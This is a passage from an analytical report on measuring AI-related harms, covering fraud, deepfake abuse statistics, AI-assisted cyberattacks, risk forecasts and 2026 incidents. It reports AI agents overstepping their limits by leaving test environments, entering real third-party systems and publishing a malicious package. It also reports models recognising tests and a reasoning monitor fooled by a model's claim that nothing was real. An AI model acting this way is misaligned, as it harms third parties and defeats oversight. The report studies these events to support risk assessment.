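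Fraud does well on the first of the four questions for finding a governance gap, since it is illegal everywhere. Enforcement is the main weakness. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. American police can't simply arrest the people running them. The rules also cover few of the companies that supply the tools. When Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. Requiring such a check would be a feasible way to strengthen the rules, although a determined gang could switch to an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose developer can't monitor or withdraw it after release. Whether banks should refund victims is a separate question about who bears the loss.

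### Sexual images made without consent

Financial loss is a poor measure of harm from sexual abuse. In 2025, people under 20 filed 11,316 complaints with the FBI about sextortion, which means threats to publish sexual images. Their losses averaged $115. The bureau warns that shame and fear often keep victims from asking for help. Analysts should count victims and record severity separately, without adding either to the fraud losses.

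The main source on child abuse images is the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that IWF analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

The growth rate depends almost entirely on what one counts. The charity's press release, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), gives a 14% rise in images and videos together. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which may contain many images. Subtracting the videos from the total shows that still images fell:

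| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Reports with AI material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | about 7,030 | about 4,500 | down by over a third |

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 40% more in half the time, or 2.8 times the 2025 rate. Comparing the 6,310 images with the 8,029 items counted in 2025 would wrongly suggest that growth has slowed, because the 8,029 items include videos.

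The 491 reports of AI material are still a small fraction of the 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds in the IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. The share is higher for videos. According to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, about 5% of the criminal videos found in 2025 were AI-generated, and 65% of those fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos. These counts all depend on where analysts looked. In 2023, for example, the IWF found more than 20,000 AI-generated images, not all of them illegal, on one dark-web forum in one month.

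Surveys can reach victims whose images analysts never see. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports on household surveys in 11 countries, each covering children aged 12 to 17 and a parent or carer. The results imply that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some countries the rate was 1 in 25. At that rate, a survey of 1,000 children would find 40 victims, and sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 2.8% to 5.2%. Some children won't disclose the abuse in their own home, and others don't know that the picture exists. A few may have counted crude edits that needed no AI.

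Reports to the authorities give far lower figures than surveys do. British children can use Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. The service received 420 reports of faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, which notes that some of the fakes may have been made without AI. Britain has about 5 million children aged 12 to 17. If only one in a thousand were a victim each year, a much lower rate than the surveys found elsewhere, there would be 5,000 victims a year, compared with about 840 reports a year at the rate seen in early 2026.

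The share of harm attributable to AI is probably close to one for faked nudes of classmates, because few teenagers had the skill or patience to make them with the image-editing software available twenty years ago. AI may add little to the number of images viewed by an adult who already collects abuse images. It can still add victims, because offenders train models on photographs of real abuse and generate new images of the same children.

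The main technical defence also works less well against new images. Charities and platforms keep lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images and block any copy. The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its list in 2025. A newly generated image won't match anything on these lists until an analyst has seen it, and it may have spread by then.

### The Grok case

The largest known episode began in late December 2025 on the social network X. Users replied to photographs of women and children and told Grok, xAI's chatbot on the site, to undress them. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. It estimated that, of all the images, about 3 million were sexualised and about 23,000 appeared to show children.

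The second figure is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Neither figure is a count of victims, because the researchers did not establish who had consented or how many pictures began as photographs of real people. The New York Times made a narrower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. It also found that Grok had produced only about 300,000 images of any kind in the nine days before, which is strong evidence that users would not have made most of these pictures otherwise. Other "nudify" tools were available throughout, but a free tool inside a large social network made the abuse much easier and gave it an audience.

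Regulators acted quickly, but only after the images had spread. X first limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, and X said the same day that it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened a case under its platform law on 26 January.

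British law had gaps on two of the four questions. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. Ofcom also said it could not investigate images made in the stand-alone Grok service, because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. X could easily have applied its January restriction before launch, so a duty to test for this abuse would very likely have prevented most of it.

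Britain has since made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to make child abuse material, with prison terms of up to five years, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The government has also moved to let approved bodies such as the IWF test models for this ability. The ban on the images had hindered safety testing, because a developer who checked whether a model would produce one risked committing the crime.

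No US federal law expressly banned AI generators of abuse images as of March 2026, according to the IWF, and one district court had held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images. Since May 2026, platforms in the US have had to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request. UNICEF wants companies to stop the images from circulating in the first place. The EU's ban on tools that make such images applies only from 2 December 2026. The IWF (2026) urged the EU to act when it published its new image counts in October.

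### Cyberattacks on hospitals, small firms and public bodies

AI developers have published the best-documented cases of AI-assisted cybercrime. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The agent did much of the technical work and helped set the ransom amounts. Anthropic closed the accounts and built a tool to detect similar behaviour, but only after the data had been stolen.

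Three months later Anthropic described a campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, and the attackers got into a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords or overstated what it had found, so the attackers had to check its results.

Reports like these prove that the abuse occurs, but they can't be used to count it. A developer sees only its own customers, and one that monitors closely will find more abuse than one that doesn't. Nobody can monitor a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. The reports also give ransom demands, not losses. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the ransoms would have totaled $8.5 million, but most of the damage from such attacks usually comes from interrupted work and repairs.

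Official figures understate the damage from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each. The total is this low because it excludes lost business, time, wages and equipment, and because some victims report no amount at all. Only 16 of the complaints mentioned AI, and their reported losses totaled $0.

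One attack shows how much this method misses. In February 2024, criminals locked the systems of Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and said the attack cost about $3.1 billion that year, nearly a hundred times the FBI's ransomware total for 2025. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74% of hospitals said the attack had affected patient care.

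Ransomware can also cause deaths. The economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay compared patients in American hospitals before and during attacks, and estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people, from 2016 to 2021. Such studies rarely include smaller organisations, but the FBI received more than 1,400 ransomware complaints from organisations outside critical sectors, most often law firms and contractors such as electricians.

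There is no public evidence that AI played any part in the Change Healthcare attack. The criminals used a stolen password on a system that did not require a second proof of identity, and American health-data rules did not expressly require one. For this kind of harm, the governance gap is often in ordinary security law. AI governance has a gap too, because developers mostly choose for themselves which misuse to disclose. An extortion campaign against 17 organisations falls far below the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law.

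### Forecasts and incident databases

People tend to rely on forecasts where measurements are missing. In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte, which advises banks on fraud, predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The forecast evidently covers fraud of every kind, since its starting point is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime in 2023, but writers often quote the $40 billion as the cost of AI fraud. Losses reported to the FBI have since grown by about 29% a year, close to the 32% that Deloitte assumed. The forecast could turn out right about the total, but that would not show how much of the loss was due to AI.

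Companies that sell fraud detection also publish figures on attempted fraud. Onfido, which checks identity documents, announced a 3,000% rise in deepfake attempts for 2023. The rise was from a very low base and covered only attempts against Onfido's own customers. Counting attempts also doesn't measure harm, since a blocked attempt costs the victim nothing.

Incident databases give the most misleading totals when read as counts of harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best known. The OECD's monitor uses language models to collect incidents from the international news and has more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit news, industry and academic reports and has just over 1,600. This tenfold difference comes mostly from how the databases collect entries. A rise in either total may reflect more journalists writing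 about AI.

Lists based on news reports also repeat the reports' errors. UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million children covers 11 countries, but To Vima's *UNICEF Warns 1 Million Children Exposed to AI Deepfakes* describes the children as "worldwide", which makes a partial count look like a very low global one.

Poorer countries are the most likely to be missing from the data. A theft of $40 from a mobile-money account in rural Tanzania is unlikely to reach an international newspaper, even if it was a month's savings. Complaint systems have the same weakness. The FBI received 7,479 complaints from Canada in 2025 and 5,879 from India, which has about 35 times as many people. India's government counted roughly 2.3 million cybercrime incidents in 2024, with losses of about $2.7 billion.

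To find harms that the databases miss, Rowe and colleagues had a language model search 5.7 million Reddit posts. It flagged 575,000 as about harm from AI, but a hand-checked sample showed that 30% of the flagged posts were flagged wrongly. The rest include worries as well as actual events, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The method can give early warning of a new type of harm, but it can't estimate how common that harm is. Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on how often AI-assisted crime occurs, and how severe it is, "remains limited". Household surveys like UNICEF's are the best available way to fill this gap, because they reach people whose experiences don't interest newspapers or the police.

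### What AI does for defenders

AI also prevents crime, so an estimate of its net effect has to include the losses it prevents. The US Treasury said that machine learning helped it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the year to September 2024, slightly more than all the AI-tagged losses in the FBI's data for 2025. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software.

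The counterfactual test also applies to defence. Older methods would have recovered some of the $1 billion, just as some of the $893 million would have been lost without AI. The Treasury's gain also doesn't offset the victims' losses, because it goes to taxpayers and not to the pensioner. Security updates reach people unevenly too. A large bank can install one within hours, while an electrician with four employees may not know it exists.

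### Whether the crime would happen anyway

Sceptics of AI misuse argue that criminals already have everything they need. The fraud data partly support them, since losses grew faster before ChatGPT than after it. So does an experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), who sent 101 volunteers emails designed to make them click on a link. Generic emails fooled 12% of recipients. Emails tailored to each person fooled 54%, whether human experts wrote them or an AI system did the research and writing by itself. Using AI would therefore not have made the emails of a gang that already employs skilled writers more persuasive.

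But it would have saved on wages, which can change who becomes a victim. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one target in 2,000 pays and loses $4,000, so each target is worth an average of $2 to the gang. If a human worker costs $5 per target, the gang leaves these people alone. If a chatbot costs 10 cents per target, the gang makes $1.90 on each. The added victims would be people whose savings were previously too small to be worth stealing, or who speak a language that few fraudsters knew. They would barely change the national total, because each loses little.

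The argument that the crime would happen anyway is fairly strong for established fraud gangs and for the ransomware attacks recorded up to 2025. It is weak for sexual deepfakes, because people who would never have made such an image without the tool have become offenders. For cyberattacks, the argument may be going out of date, because nearly all the loss data predate the 2026 models, whose abilities led the ESRB to rate systemic cyber risk as "severe".

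## How to estimate catastrophic and systemic risks

An investigator can, at least in principle, count the victims of fraud and wrongful refusals. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so estimating the risk of one means working out how it could happen and judging how likely each step is. The estimate also depends on how "catastrophe" is defined. The experts in a large 2026 survey used a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, far above the one in California's SB 53. An attack that cost $3.1 billion, as the one on Change Healthcare did, would qualify under California's $1 billion threshold if a frontier model had materially contributed to it, but would reach only 3% of the survey's financial threshold.

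### Four pathways

*Mass-casualty misuse* happens when someone uses AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack systems that people need to stay alive. The attacker needs the intention, the materials, practical skill and a way to deliver the weapon, and an attack usually fails if any of these is missing. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people rather than thousands. The worry is that AI could supply the skills such groups lack.

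*Loss of control* happens when a capable system does something its developer and users don't want and they can't stop it in time. The system must be able to cause serious harm and tend to do so in some circumstances, and the safeguards around it must fail. A system that will do almost anything to finish a task may be dangerous enough, even if it isn't hostile to people.

In a *cascade*, a failure spreads through connected infrastructure or finance. If each failed institution brings down *m* others on average, and *m* is below 1, one initial failure leads to about 1/(1 − *m*) failures in total, or 2 when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If *m* is 1 or above, the failure can spread through the whole network. Shared suppliers and similar models raise *m*, so a small increase in dependence can double the damage from the next failure while the system still appears stable.

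A catastrophe can develop through *accumulation*, without a single disaster to start it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost trust weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

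Small harms can accumulate if institutions repair them slowly. If AI does *d* units of damage a year, and courts, regulators and voters repair a share *r* of the outstanding damage each year, the backlog settles at *d*/*r*. With 10 new units a year, it settles at 20 if institutions repair half of it annually and at 100 if they repair a tenth. Weak governance lowers *r*, above all when injured people have no remedy. Damage can also lower *r* by itself, for example when people stop using courts they no longer trust, and the backlog may then never settle.

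Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one form of accumulation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and companies need the labour, taxes and consent of ordinary people, so they have to take account of them. As AI replaces workers, officials and creators, strikes, consumer choices and votes lose some of their force, without anyone planning it or any system malfunctioning. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states do now.

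The argument assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all work, and that voters won't tax or restrict it while they still have the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any company or state that holds back will lose out to its competitors. That seems right for a small country or a single firm, but less obviously so for a large economy whose market every developer wants access to.

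### Why there are no base rates

Insurers can estimate next year's house fires from past ones. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and a few years without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. Four years without a catastrophe would still have a 5% chance if λ were 0.75, an average of three catastrophes every four years. The record therefore rules out only rates far higher than most people worried about AI catastrophes expect. The rate also isn't constant, because the models of 2022 couldn't do most of what the models of 2026 can.

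Past events can help estimate the risk from some pathways, but loss of control over AI has no comparable precedent. Economists have long records of financial crises, and outages show how faults spread through shared software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

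Analysts therefore rely on capability tests, near misses and expert judgement, and often multiply several guesses together. Suppose, for illustration, that five groups a year try to cause mass casualties with a pathogen and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The risk is then 0.05% a year. If AI makes each group ten times more likely to succeed, the risk rises to 0.5% a year, or about 2.5% over five years. A capability test can help to estimate the factor of ten but not the number of groups, which may grow if AI makes an attempt look feasible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence that people try, as it includes biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

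### What capability tests can rule out

Capability tests are most reassuring when the model fails them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't mean that the models would have given such help, since a novice may be unable to carry out a procedure in a laboratory even when a model can answer every written question about it.

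Model developers are also running out of tests that are hard enough. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic.

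Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. At that pace, evaluators who spend a year building a test will face models with time horizons ten times as long as when they started.

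Bengio and colleagues warn that models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model can recognise tests, its score is a lower bound on what it can do.

### The test incidents of 2026

A near miss is a real event that could have ended much worse. Nuclear regulators in the United States study near misses by estimating, for each serious fault at a reactor, the probability that it would have led to core damage. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate the probability that each near miss in a year would have become a catastrophe.

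The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far for estimating these risks. In each case below, developers were testing how well their models could attack computer systems, and the models entered real systems.

| Models | What happened | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype | Left a closed test and entered production systems to find test answers | Hugging Face, including five customer datasets |
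| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems that installed it, and a security company whose database the model entered |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target | The company, which lost records, and its users, whose data the model downloaded |
| An internal Anthropic research model | Entered outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | The account holders |
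| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Other third parties |

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the company later recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

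In Anthropic's four cases, the models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases in July. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation, but it withdrew that interpretation in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real.

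The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Researchers reran the episode from various points and edited what the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempted concealment, coordination between agents or goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases.

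These incidents meet part of the description of loss of control. The models could get into real systems and tended to do so under pressure to finish, but the developers had switched off the usual safeguards for the test. Anthropic calculated that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. That monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

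The rate of such incidents depends heavily on how one counts them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet and found the three July incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. But when researchers rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The transcript rate is low mostly because the dangerous situation rarely arose, whereas the simulation measured what the model did once it was in that situation.

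A forecast needs both the rate at which AI agents take harmful actions and the number of risky situations they are put in. Two newer Claude models took harmful actions about 30% of the time in the same simulation, which is an improvement. But if companies put agents into four times as many risky situations, the number of incidents would still rise by half.

The UK AI Security Institute reported one more case in August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), bringing the total to six incidents. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the year's risk from this source would be 0.6%. Nobody has published a defensible figure for that chance. It was probably much lower for models that stole test answers than it would be for a model that entered a power grid's control system.

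### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to turn such evidence into an overall judgement about misalignment, which means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. It first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It then makes claims about how likely the company's safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if one of these assumptions is wrong. The report also lists weak points, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

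According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading guide, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". The blogger also notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. An estimate that assumed those filters were working would have been too low during that period.

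In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

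This review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating itself, because safeguards can keep working as models improve, while limited ability protects less with every new model. A judgement about the models of July 2026 may therefore not hold for those of 2027.

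### What 272 experts expect

The most detailed expert estimates come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these specialists, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered the 24 risks in the MIT repository over a five-year horizon, and participants rated severity only for risks within their expertise.

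For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or human rights. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it.

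Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by September 2030. The table shows the highest-rated risks and those that stayed above 10% with mitigation:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
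| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | over 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | over 10% | 12% |

The experts regard some distributional harms as potential catastrophes. With mitigation, they rated inequality and unemployment (11%) about as likely to reach catastrophic levels as weapons and cyberattacks (12%), and more likely than misaligned AI (9%). Their explanations were mostly about economic structure. One wrote that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes concentrated power hard to reverse by technical means alone. Even with mitigation, the experts gave every risk on the list, including unfair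 discrimination, at least a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic.

This result comes partly from the scale. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which puts a million deaths at over $10 trillion, more than a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. An economic harm can therefore qualify as catastrophic at a far lower level than a deadly one. If each job paid $70,000, the shortfall of 1.5 million American white-collar jobs would mean $105 billion a year in missing pay. AI accounts for an unknown part of that shortfall, and other people may receive some of the money as profits or lower prices. But a change in the labour market could clearly pass $100 billion without causing what most people would call a catastrophe.

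The wording makes this worse, because the scale describes catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse" even though $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's annual output. An expert who pictured economic collapse would have given a lower probability than one who pictured a loss of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that "authoritarian lock-in", which also counts as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

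### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk but had no known record of accurate forecasting, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to join such a study. About 79% of those who gave a region were from North America or Europe. Only 66 of the 272 participants listed inequality among their areas of expertise, 80 listed concentrated power, and 34 listed environmental harm.

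Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but an event had to kill some 800 million people to count. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which would still allow a figure of about 2% instead of 21.5%.

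The averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the mean is 5.9%, although none of them gave that estimate. People asked to spread 100 points over five boxes may leave a few in the last box out of caution. This could help explain why the last box got at least 5% for every risk, including exposure to toxic content.

The percentages should not be added together, because the risks overlap. For example, an engineered pathogen could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The study did not collect estimates of a combined probability, so it does not support any figure for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe.

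Comparisons between the two scenarios also need care because mitigation was described in a single sentence, and one expert may have imagined voluntary tests while another imagined a licensing system. The nine- or ten-point falls for the highest risks might mean that those risks are easier to reduce, or only that they started higher. The study did not cover which measures work or what they cost. The experts also could not consider the incidents of 2026, which happened after the final round. The percentages are most useful for identifying risks that deserve closer study, and even the order within the top five is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

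### The sceptical case, one year on

Some researchers think no evidence supports the hypothesis these numbers describe. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued in late November 2025 that the case for catastrophe depends on AI improving itself, becoming superintelligent and then turning lethal, and that nobody had observed any of these steps in sixty years. El Louadi therefore classes job losses, bias and concentrated power as observable risks, and self-improvement and superintelligent misalignment as speculative ones. El Louadi also thinks talk of catastrophe is a distraction, but that is a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is.

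On self-improvement, El Louadi wrote that humans had conceived every major advance in AI design and that progress was becoming more expensive. Annual research spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6. The MMLU comparison is weak evidence because gains must shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%. Time horizons have no such ceiling, and their growth has sped up. METR's estimate of their doubling time has fallen from about seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months now.

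AI has also begun to speed up its own development. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

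Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. El Louadi's narrowest claim still holds, because no one has shown a system that improves itself indefinitely without people, but the broader claim that models play no real part in their own improvement is out of date.

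The claim about "autonomous strategic awareness" has held up less well. Models now sometimes recognise when they are being tested. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its actions, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Most people would also call it strategy when an agent spends days finding a way into another company's systems. But in Anthropic's incidents and the one at Hugging Face, the agents used strategy to complete tasks that the developers had set. The public evidence from these incidents does not show a model pursuing long-term aims of its own.

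El Louadi's third claim was that nobody had observed lethal misalignment that resists correction, and that ordinary techniques were making catastrophic failures rarer by orders of magnitude each year. There is still no known case of a misaligned model killing large numbers of people. The drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation shows that developers can reduce such behaviour, but the improvement is much smaller than El Louadi described. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and it could not find a single root cause.

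Sixty years without these events should make people more sceptical that they will happen, but only slightly. For most of that time, no system existed that could have improved itself or escaped, so those years provide almost no evidence about the risk. Recent years provide only a little, because even if the panel's estimate of 21.5% over five years were right and the risk were spread evenly, any one year would still have a 95% chance of passing without a catastrophe.

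El Louadi's distinction between observable and speculative risks is also less firm than it looks. The evidence for job displacement is a forecast, based on exposure, that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk". The chain from self-improvement to superintelligence matters mainly for loss of control. A terrorist helped by a chatbot, a faulty model used by many banks, or a slow loss of political influence could each cause enormous harm without it. The concentration of power that most worries El Louadi is also a large part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

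### The kinds of harm side by side

The first four rows of the table draw mostly on things that have happened, though the evidence on jobs is weaker than the rest. The last four are largely judgements about what would happen. "Cause" means proof that AI, and not something else, produced the effect.

| Kind of harm | Frequency | Scale | Reversibility | Visibility of victims | Ease of proving cause | Compensation |
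|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful automated decisions | Constant | Hundreds of thousands of people in one scheme | Money yes, lost homes and years no | Partial, since many never appeal | Fairly easy with access to the files | Possible, often years late |
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Continuous, if AI is a cause | Possibly millions of people | Partial | Very low, since nobody dismissed them | Hard | Only through taxes and public programmes |
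| Fraud | Daily | $893 million in AI-tagged US complaints in 2025 | Good if banks act within days | Low, since most victims don't report | Easy for the crime, hard for AI's share | Possible if someone recovers the money or a bank pays |
| Sexual deepfakes | Daily | At least 1.2 million children a year in 11 countries | Poor, since copies keep circulating | Low, because of shame and fear | Usually easy | Partial |
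| Mass-casualty misuse | No known case with AI | Thousands to millions of deaths | None for the dead | High afterwards | Moderate for the attacker, hard for AI's share | Inadequate, since losses could exceed any company's assets |
| Loss of control | Small incidents in 2026, no catastrophe | From one company to, at worst, everyone | Good so far, perhaps none at worst | High once someone detects it | Fairly easy if logs survive | Possible for small incidents only |
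| Cascade through infrastructure or finance | Rare, with precedents that didn't involve AI | Billions of dollars to a whole economy | Mostly good, over years | Moderate, since losses are widely spread | Hard, with many causes at once | Partial, and largely from governments |
| Accumulation | Continuous, if it is happening | Whole societies | Worse the longer it lasts | Very low | Very hard | None that fits, since the loss is one of influence |

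## How to trace who bears the cost

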